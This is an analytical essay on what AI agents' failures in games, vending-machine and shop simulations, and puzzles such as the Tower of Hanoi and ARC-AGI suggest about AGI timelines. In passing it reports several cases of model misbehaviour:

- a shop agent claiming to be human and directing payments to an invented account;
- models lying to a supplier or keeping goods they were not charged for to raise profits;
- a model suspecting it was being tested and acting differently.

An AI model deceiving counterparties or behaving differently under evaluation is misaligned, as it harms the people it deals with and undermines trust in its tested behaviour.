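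Wyeth correctly predicted that companies would solve the game, that engineers would adapt the harnesses, and that the models would know the guides. His point about harnesses applies strongly to Gemini's first victory but much less to Fable 5's, so memorisation is his best remaining argument. If he is right that models would have beaten such a famous game sooner or later even with AGI decades away, their success is only weak evidence for short timelines. But this does not support his original claim. Kokotajlo found the 69 hours in Mt. Moon unsurprising, and Wyeth never explained why such a failure should have been much less likely if AGI were near.

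Marks was right to separate vision from memory and executive function, although the switches in Victory Road show that a failure of one can easily look like a failure of another. His objection to the human baseline also still applies. Fable 5 took 50 hours, about twice the time listed on a website of keen players, but we don't know whether an ordinary child would be faster or slower. In 2025 one commenter proposed streaming a six-year-old playing the game with no internet and no help, which would still be the simplest way to find out.

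## What did the vending-machine and shop experiments show?

Running a small shop is much closer to paid work than finishing a video game is, and the money left at the end is a natural score. The start-up Andon Labs has been putting AI agents in charge of businesses since early 2025 to see what goes wrong, first in simulation and then with real customers.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent could search the web for wholesalers, email them, check its stock and bank balance, and keep notes. A second AI stood in for a human helper who filled the machine, collected cash and changed prices. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies using information about real companies. A formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, weather, day of the week and choice of products.

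None of these tasks is hard, but a run lasted up to 2,000 messages and usually used about 25 million tokens. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens at a time. Each model made five attempts, scored by final net worth (cash plus the value of unsold stock). The four main models scored as follows.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
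| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one person, one attempt) | $844 | – | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Sonnet's average was well above the human score, but that score comes from one person who had never seen the task and spent five hours on it. The person reached only day 67, while o3-mini reached day 222, and more days mean more sales. The table therefore can't show whether the person or the models did the job better, but it does show how erratic the models were. Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, while in its best it tracked the average daily sales of each product and noticed that weekends were busier.

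### From a late delivery to the FBI

The shortest Sonnet run lasted about 18 simulated days. On the expected delivery date, Sonnet assumed that the stock it had ordered was already in storage and told its helper to fill the machine. But deliveries could arrive later in the day, so the helper found nothing and reported an error. Waiting and checking again would have solved the problem.

Instead, Sonnet concluded that something was badly wrong. It also misremembered the rules, believing that the business would fail after ten days without sales rather than ten days of unpaid fees. It looked for a support team that did not exist, emailed imaginary executives about the coming collapse, and then announced that it had closed the business. When the simulation kept charging $2 a day, Sonnet took this for theft and reported a "cyber financial crime" to the FBI, though it still had $476. Whenever the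 harness prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead. This went on for nearly 700 messages, and its last reply was blank.

Backlund and Petersson found that most breakdowns began when the model misread a delivery date. After making this mistake, o3-mini typed out the names of its tools for about 1,300 messages instead of using them. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote despairingly that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its money left. Few runs recovered. In one that did, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that the business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it worked out from the date on an old email that the goods had arrived after it tried to load them, and it began selling.

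The date a model's sales stopped was only weakly related to the date its context window filled up, with a correlation of 0.17 across nine models. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its context window had filled up, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history. Backlund and Petersson conclude that long inputs can't fully explain the failures. Poor use of memory could still be part of the explanation. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its notes every day and never read any of them, and its false belief about the deliveries did the same kind of damage as the false notes in Pokémon.

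People share stories like the letter to the FBI, but some of the experiment's runs went well. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs, and o3-mini did so in four. The same model with the same tools could run the business properly on one attempt and abandon it on another, so Sonnet evidently knew enough about shopkeeping but was unreliable. In early 2025, people with short timelines and people with long ones both expected agents to be unreliable, so the breakdowns hardly favoured either view.

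### How small errors add up

An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right will probably fail a 3,000-step job if an error is equally likely at every step and the agent can never recover from one. Its chance of finishing without an error is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The ability to recover changes this result completely. If e is the chance of an error at each step, r is the share of errors that the agent notices and puts right, and n is the number of steps, then the chance of reaching the end without a lasting error is

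P = [1 − e(1 − r)]ⁿ

| Errors per step | Share put right | Chance of completing 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 5% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 99% | 74% |

An agent that makes ten times as many errors but corrects 99% of them is far more dependable than a careful one that can't correct its errors. Human shopkeepers order the wrong thing fairly often, but they stay in business because they notice and fix their mistakes.

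An agent also has to recover quickly. If it goes wrong once every 1,000 steps and takes 10 steps to recover, it loses about 1% of its time. If recovery takes 1,000 steps, it loses half.

This arithmetic makes a ruined business weaker evidence for long timelines than it looks. A model that fails 95% of the time may need only a tenfold cut in its rate of lasting errors to succeed 74% of the time, and the change would seem sudden to observers who see only the final result. Halving the rate of lasting errors doubles the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success, which is the kind of growth METR sees in coding time horizons. However, we can't use the formula to predict how fast error rates will fall. It also treats errors as independent, and in Vending-Bench they weren't. One misunderstanding about deliveries ruined many runs, even if the agent was careful everywhere else,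 so correcting it would have rescued many runs at once.

### A real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs also set up a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, which Anthropic reported in June 2025, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet nicknamed Claudius ran the shop and lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that staff goaded Claudius into selling tungsten cubes (small, very heavy blocks of metal) far below cost, and that at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

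By December 2025 the business was doing much better. Few weeks still ended in a loss, and Claudius had opened branches in New York and London. It had moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, but the model was only one of the changes. Anthropic had also changed its instructions and given it a customer database, a web browser, reminders, a way to collect payment before ordering, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. The staff, who were its customers, had also begun to tire of pressing it for discounts.

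Anthropic reports no run of the old model with the new tools, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the model. The company does consider the new procedures among the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests with low prices and optimistic delivery dates. In the second, it had to research both before replying, which made its prices higher and its delivery dates more realistic.

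A second agent, installed as chief executive under the name Seymour Cash, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. On some nights, Cash and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Both agents ran on the same model, which Anthropic thinks is why Cash shared so many of Claudius's blind spots. If so, a second copy of a model is a poor safeguard against errors the first tends to make.

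People need procedures too, and a new employee would also sell fewer things at a loss if the till displayed the cost price. So an agent's need for such help is not a sign that it lacks general ability. It matters more that Anthropic and Andon Labs noticed the problems and designed most of the remedies. An agent that could do this itself would be much closer to replacing a manager.

Claudius remained easy to fool. It and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Staff also convinced it that they had elected a colleague, Mihir, as chief executive. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later tried the system in their own office. According to Futurism, the agent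 started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arise because training models to be helpful leads them to treat customers like friends. Given Toner's point about adversaries, Claudius's gullibility is a serious flaw in a shopkeeper but only weak evidence about when AI could automate AI research.

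Six months of ordinary upgrades removed most of the losses, which is modest evidence that the first phase had not exposed a fixed limit. However, the test was lenient, because people still stocked the shelves and rescued Claudius from awkward situations with customers.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs used its experience with real machines to build a harder simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. Suppliers may overcharge the agent, try to swap the goods, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent again starts with $500 but has better tools for notes and reminders. A run covers a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end. Every model works under the same conditions, so differences in score can be attributed to the models rather than their tools, which wasn't possible in Project Vend.

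The table gives averages over five or six runs, from Andon Labs' leaderboard and its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), both as of late September 2026. The last column compares each score with the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn.

| Model | Final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
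| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |

The best models no longer break down. According to Andon Labs, they keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline, and they stand out by finding good suppliers and bargaining persistently. Astra would have made a large profit even after its fees, which come to $810 for a year. *Vending-Bench* had found collapses in every model it tested, but about a year and a half later, these were therefore no longer the main problem for leading models, at least in this simulation. Many people with long timelines would have expected slower progress, so this counts somewhat in favour of short timelines.

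The gap between the models' earnings and $63,000 is evidence on the other side, but it is hard to know how strong. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the figure as Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could reach, and infers that top models capture only a small fraction of skilled human performance. But the estimate is not a score that a person has achieved. A real shopkeeper would have to discover the strategy while dealing with dishonest suppliers, and might earn much less.

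Forecasts of how long the gap will last depend on how one extends the record scores. Andon Labs fits a straight line to them, with a rise of $822 a month. At that rate the best model would reach $63,000 in the middle of 2031. But the top score nearly doubled in seven months, from about $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to $15,515 for Astra in September. If it kept doubling at that pace, it would reach $63,000 around the end of 2027. The second projection rests on only two scores, and neither projection accounts for the possibility that the last improvements may be the hardest.

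Newer models also don't always earn more. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post from May 2026, reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. Some models raise their profits dishonestly. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that it had been paying about 21% less than it really had, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for. A model can therefore score low because it has more scruples rather than less ability. But scruples can't explain all the differences in scores, because Andon Labs says that Astra, the highest scorer, never lied.

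Some models also recognise the test. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had come twelfth after spending much of the simulated year wondering whether it was being tested. It recalled from the original paper that every product had a price elasticity and a base level of sales. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices. The model was partly right, since the designers do include cheats and bankruptcies, but its suspicions make the result doubtful evidence of how it would run a real business.

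### Agents against beginners

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a study from China, offers a better comparison with people. It simulates a year of running an online shop, using records of 98,843 real products from a wholesale site owned by Alibaba. The agent chooses what to list, sets prices and manages its cash. It finds out quickly when a supplier raises a price, but refunds and bad reviews arrive long after the decision that caused them. Eight models each did the simulation three times with a simple harness and three times with Hermes, a richer harness with built-in memory, planning and the ability to run code. Three people who had never run an online shop did the same job.

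On average, the people finished with 217,610 yuan. The best combination of model and harness, Alibaba's own Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, averaged 59,460 yuan, or 27.3% of the human average. A crude program that checked the shop daily and replaced unsuitable products from a market report made 24,480 yuan, beating six of the sixteen combinations. Both the model and the harness mattered. Hermes raised final assets by 53% on average, though it raised them by 188% for one model and slightly lowered them for another. With the simple harness, the best model earned about six times as much as the worst.

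Many agents lost coherence in ways that resemble the first vending-machine experiment. Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 of one run that its shop could not be saved, and then did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 chances to act. Qwen3.7-Max wrongly concluded that the year ended on day 285 and stopped filling empty places in the shop. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, and cut its range from 47 products to three.

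With the simple harness, GPT-5.6 Sol worked steadily all year and used its tools almost as often as the people did, but it earned only 19% as much. The people moved into more expensive goods as their cash grew, and they followed the seasons more closely. The remaining gap seems to involve judgement as well as persistence, and judgement about a particular market is hard to practise when feedback is slow.

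These results are more awkward for short timelines than the early breakdowns were, because the models date from the middle of 2026 and three beginners are a low bar, though also a very small sample. They count much more against Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 than against a forecast of 2030. Every combination still made money on average, and the test came before GPT-6 Astra, which scored 61% higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Vending-Bench 2. But another simulation also counts against short timelines. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) asked agents to run a software start-up for 500 days, and most of the leading models went bankrupt.

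In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a full-sized shop, opening Andon Market in San Francisco with a budget of $100,000. The shop is managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), it was not yet profitable that September. That alone is weak evidence, because a new shop paying $7,500 a month in rent might well lose money under a human manager too.

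Luna's management of its staff is more revealing. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. The policy stayed in its files, but nothing in the daily running of the shop led Luna to look for it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after people at Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for existing policies. In July, by then running on Claude Fable 5, it recorded "no issue" when another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner.

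## What do failures on simple puzzles show?

A model's failure on a simple puzzle should be easier to interpret than a shop's losses, which can have many causes, including bad luck. A puzzle takes minutes and has a right answer. But people often choose a puzzle because AI gets it wrong.

### Letters, lines and trick questions

The best-known failure of this kind is miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* reports that critics in late 2024 cited this mistake as a sign that AI was reaching a plateau. The article itself argues that AI was advancing quickly but still had a very long way to go. A model can avoid the mistake by writing the word out one letter at a time before counting, or by running a one-line program. The mistake comes from the way software cuts text into tokens, so it was about as likely whether AGI was three years away or thirty.

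Counting line crossings matters more, because many jobs involve looking at things. The results Toner discusses date from 2024. AI vision has improved since then, as GPT-5's spatial reasoning score and the later Pokémon runs show, though neither repeats the line test. The skill is also easy to train, because a program can generate any number of line drawings with the correct counts. So even a terrible score in 2024 was weak evidence that the weakness would last.

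A model may fail a trick question that seems to test common sense because it has read the answer to a similar riddle many times. Asked which is heavier, two kilograms of feathers or one kilogram of steel, it may reply that they weigh the same, which is the answer to the familiar riddle with one kilogram of each. Once a trick question becomes famous, its answer also gets into the training data, so a later model's success with the same wording is weak evidence that it has improved. A fair retest needs a new question of the same kind.

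AI models also make simple mistakes in everyday use. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an April 2025 post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, complains that GPT-4o and o3-mini would routinely claim that an event in 2025 had caused one in 2024, while listing both dates. This is better evidence than a wrong answer to a riddle, because nobody designed the question to catch the model out. But the post doesn't report how many questions it took to find such mistakes, so we can't work out how common they were.

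### The Tower of Hanoi

Researchers have tested AI models on long mechanical puzzles much more systematically. In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, on four such puzzles. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place. The player can move only one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The same method works at every size, so a larger puzzle is longer but no harder to understand.

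The Apple team collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight disks and fell to nearly zero with more. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Most models failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in only 11 moves.

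As the puzzles approached the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. They failed at about the same size even when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

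Newspapers covered the paper, and some critics took it as proof that the models cannot reason at all. Within days, Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. The Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving these impossible puzzles.

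Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space for their Tower of Hanoi answers, or stopped early to avoid running out. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer can fit the moves for 12 disks but not 13. One model's output stopped partway with the explanation "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one with very high accuracy, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials.

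The point about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles from a revised version. This hardly improved the models' results, since they had already failed with three pairs. The point about space is weaker. Lawsen estimates that a solution for eight disks needs about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have. But that would explain why a model stopped early and left its list of moves unfinished, not why these models made wrong moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

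Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both points on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time so that length would not be a problem, but the model still had trouble at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, having trouble with as few as four disks and often moving the same disks back and forth endlessly. In solvable versions of River Crossing, however, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but found four or five pairs in a boat for three much harder. The number of moves was evidently a poor guide to how hard the model would find a puzzle.

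Small errors adding up, as they do in a long run of Vending-Bench, can't fully explain the collapse. If a model makes its first mistake at around move 40, its error rate is roughly 1 in 40, and at that rate it would finish the 31 moves for five disks only about 46% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always finished them. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, so its errors became more frequent as the puzzle grew. Familiarity may be part of the reason. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had few solutions in their training data.

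Researchers have since found ways to get much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a 20-disk tower, which takes just over a million moves. It split the task into single moves and chose each move by a vote among several attempts. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that two leading models working alone still broke down on long chains of dependent steps, but that letting them write and run code largely prevented this.

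How much this matters for timelines depends on whether it is fair to give the models tools. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that uses code to a student who wants software in an integration exam. They also doubt that a model which can't follow steps reliably could coordinate tools on harder problems. Their comparison is reasonable for studying how models reason, but AGI is about doing the work people do, and anyone who needed a million moves at work would write a program. The 2026 results also suggest that models can use code to make up for this weakness. Shojaee and colleagues report no human scores, and plenty of people would make a mistake if they had to write down 255 moves without touching a disk. The collapse is therefore evidence about what the models of 2025 could do unaided, but only weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

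### The ARC-AGI puzzles

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. From these examples alone, the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a simple task, the first grids might contain green outlines on a black background. In the second grids, every closed outline is filled with yellow and any outline with a gap stays empty.

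Chollet designed the tasks to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, because a system can become superhuman at a game such as Go through enormous amounts of practice without being able to do anything else. Each task therefore has its own rule, gives only a few examples, and requires no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects and shapes.

The original benchmark has two successors. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but combines several rules in each task, so people need about five minutes per task instead of 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid, has a few possible actions, and must discover how the game works and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says in *ARC-AGI-3* that the designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and any resemblance to existing games. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the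 benchmarks.

Scores on all three versions started low and then rose a great deal.

| Version | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (competition winner, 2020) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, at launch) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

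The 95.0% comes from the launch page of the model's developer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The last row needs more explanation, because ARC-AGI-3 rewards efficiency as well as success. For each level that a model completes, it earns roughly

(human actions / model's actions)²

so a model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many, which would earn 4%. A total of 0.5% therefore means that the best model at launch failed to complete most levels at all. The rise since then has been fast. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's "Claude Opus 5", and Astra doubled that in September.

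Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize adds that on 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. That figure must come from the Provider Adapter run, because using so few actions would earn a score well over 62.7%.

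News reports often compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. In July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol's score tripled when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. With those settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a harness that lets a model keep its reasoning arguably makes the comparison with people fairer, while the Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike.

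The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all. It paid members of the public in San Francisco $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it, so up to eight could have failed, although six or more people finished many of the games. The baseline for the number of actions comes only from people who completed the level, which makes it more demanding than the performance of an average player. The foundation also tested ARC-AGI-2 on more than 400 untrained people to check that every task was solvable. For ARC-AGI-1, Morris and colleagues used an average human score, which was 64.2%.

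### The dispute on the EA Forum

The April 2025 post predicted that AGI would not exist on 1 January 2030 and would still not be close. Its first reason was that models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which are easy for people. In the comments, the author listed seven models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini, that had scored 0.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and said a chart of their scores would be mostly a flat line.

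Other commenters disputed some of the zeros. One argued more generally that a low score a few weeks after release shows very little, because designers often choose benchmarks that AI will take a long time to solve. In this commenter's view, anyone who had used the models already knew that they were better at some things than others, and the low scores only confirmed this. The commenter also doubted that puzzles about abstract shapes mattered much for automating intellectual work.

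The author asked why the release date should matter. A model that can handle unfamiliar problems should do well on a new benchmark immediately, and a model that first needs special training has shown that it can't handle them. This is a good argument that the models lacked this ability, but it doesn't show how long they would lack it.

The objection about selection is largely right about launch scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that every version of the benchmark is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers release a benchmark only when the best models do badly on it, a low launch score is practically certain on both the short-timeline and long-timeline views, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The EA Forum author recommended more benchmarks of tasks that people can nearly always do and AI almost never can. Such benchmarks are useful to researchers, but their launch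 scores can't help decide between the two views.

Selection doesn't remove all the evidence, though. Designers can release such a benchmark only if they can still find puzzles that people can solve and models can't, which should become difficult as AI approaches human level. In early 2026, designers could still build 135 games that ordinary people could finish and leading models mostly could not. This is weak evidence for longer timelines. It would be stronger if we knew how many other kinds of puzzle the designers had rejected because models could already solve them.

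The objection also applies poorly to ARC-AGI-1. Chollet published it before today's language models existed, so he could not have chosen its tasks to expose their weaknesses. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. Language models grew enormously during that time, but this barely raised scores. The foundation credits the eventual breakthrough to a new technique in which models reason before answering. Someone who argued in 2023 that larger models alone would not be enough had real evidence from ARC-AGI-1 and was right about this benchmark, but the missing technique arrived within about a year.

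How quickly AI improves on a benchmark after launch is better evidence than its score at launch, because designers can choose puzzles that AI fails today but can't choose how quickly it will improve. Suppose that models score near zero on a new benchmark, and that the chance of one passing 60% within six months is 30% if the short view is right and 10% if the long view is. If a model passes 60% in that time, that favours the short view by 3 to 1. If none does, that favours the long view by 90 to 70, or about 1.3 to 1. These probabilities are made up, but a rapid rise favours the short view as long as rapid progress is more likely on that view than on the long one.

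The EA Forum author wrote in the comments that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 would show incremental progress towards AGI, that continued low scores over the next several years would show slow progress or none, and that no score could show that a system was AGI. About 17 months later, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0%. By the author's own standard, there has been progress, and the first reason in the post no longer supports its conclusion. The post gave many other reasons, including the views of experts and AI's small effect on productivity, and its prediction can't be settled before 2030.

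The author also criticized the opposing theory, that AI will suddenly become superhuman, for being "consistent with pretty much any level of AI performance in the present". That is a fair criticism of anyone who predicts nothing in advance. But one commenter suggested before the results came in that models might suddenly master such puzzles "in a generation or two", which proved roughly right.

### Did developers train for the puzzles?

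A rapid rise in scores is weaker evidence if companies trained their models on the puzzles in the test. The foundation keeps its official test tasks secret, but it believes that leading models have had extensive training, intentionally or not, on tasks like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, have a program check its answers, and train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, little in the real test is new to the model.

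The foundation's puzzle files represent colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour, but the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The model had evidently seen ARC data before. This doesn't show how much of its score came from that exposure, since a model could learn the colour code from a few web pages.

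If such training is routine, the 3 to 1 ratio in the earlier example is too high. A rise in scores to 60% might then have a 60% chance if timelines are short and a 40% chance if they are long, a ratio of only 1.5 to 1. Famous benchmarks also attract unusual effort. The foundation's 2026 competitions offer $2 million in prizes, and AI companies report ARC scores when they launch models. Scores on a less famous test of the same difficulty would probably rise more slowly, so the speed of improvement on ARC is not a fair sample either.

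ARC-AGI-3 was designed to make this kind of preparation harder. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the private ones are more difficult and use mostly different mechanics. Preparation for a few games may not help with others. In an early experiment, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0.0% to 97.1%, but its score on another game stayed at 0.0%.

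Astra scored 62.7% on private games, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the result. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them, which looks like learning during play. OpenAI could still have trained it on many similar invented games, and nobody outside the company can rule that out. Even so, a model that learns new games quickly after practising on thousands of others has a fairly broad skill. The result is still evidence for shorter timelines, but it would be stronger if Astra had never practised on anything similar.

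The foundation is more pessimistic, based on the earlier versions. It argues that models reason well only where they have enough knowledge and training gave them exact feedback, whereas people can reason about things they know little about. If it is right, models will keep catching up on each new benchmark and then failing the next one. Results so far fit this, since scores fell to almost nothing with each new version. But the designers intended that drop, and models now catch up in months instead of years. A better test would be a new benchmark that nobody had checked against existing models before its release.

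A high puzzle score can be as misleading as a low one. Chollet wrote in January 2025 that passing ARC-AGI-1 "says rather little about how intelligent your system is". Second Thoughts compares AI to a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics and swimming but has never tried a sport with opponents or teammates. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. The model matched people at unfamiliar games when it could keep its reasoning, but in the simulated vending business it earned only about a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could make. By December OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi judged in *AI #197* that it had the intelligence but had become worse in many of the ways that make a model useful.

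## Do the failures share a cause that would delay human-level AI?

Taken one at a time, most of the failures described so far are weak evidence about timelines. Together they could be stronger evidence, if the lost games, failed shops and missed puzzles all happened because AI lacks a single ability that most jobs need and that current methods can't supply. Fixing the failures one by one would then bring AGI no closer. Many people with long timelines believe something like this, though they disagree about which ability is missing.

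### Candidates for the missing ability

In *A Bear Case*, a LessWrong post, Thane Ruthenis (2025) argues that models can solve only problems whose solutions were in their training data and problems very close to those. He thinks their abilities seem broader because we have a poor idea of what the training data contains. He expected reinforcement learning to make models reliable at certain fixed tasks and leave them helpless at others.

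On this theory, long tasks are hard because the agent drifts into unfamiliar territory. When it starts writing a program, its situation resembles many in its training. After a few hundred changes, the program no longer resembles anything in its training, and no memorised pattern fits it. Ruthenis thought that the agents of early 2025 were no better at staying on course than GPT-3.5-era models, and that having more memorised patterns only hid this for longer. He mentions game-playing agents that escape from loops only by accident, a description that fits Claude in Mt. Moon.

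The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training examples. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues make a similar argument about games. In a paper quoted by Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, they write that when a language model faces a game it hasn't seen before, "the result is almost certain failure".

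The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the main thing missing is *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from experience. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts that in June 2025 he called its absence a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. A model's knowledge lies in its *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons influence one another, and these stop changing when training ends. Developers can't simply let them keep changing, because new learning tends to overwrite what the model already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Human brains divide the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, and the neocortex, which adjusts more gradually.

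Wiblin reports that in October 2025 Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. Karpathy blamed a set of cognitive deficits.

These may all describe one weakness. Psychologists distinguish *crystallised intelligence*, which is knowledge and practised skill, from *fluid intelligence*, the ability to work out something new. The two usually go together in people. Nobody has time to practise everything, so a person who knows a great deal probably learned it quickly. A model can practise far more than a person can, so it may have expert knowledge of medicine and law but little ability to pick up an unfamiliar job. That would explain both why its exam results mislead us and why it gets lost in a cave.

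### Don't people have blind spots too?

Ruthenis argues that AI failures differ from the silly mistakes people make. He says a person may be good at one subject and bad at another, but a model can succeed at one task and fail at another in the same subject, even when "any human that can do A will be able to do B". Fable 5's Pokémon runs may be an example. The model crossed the first road in *FireRed* but not in *Crystal*, and a child who could play one game could almost certainly play the other.

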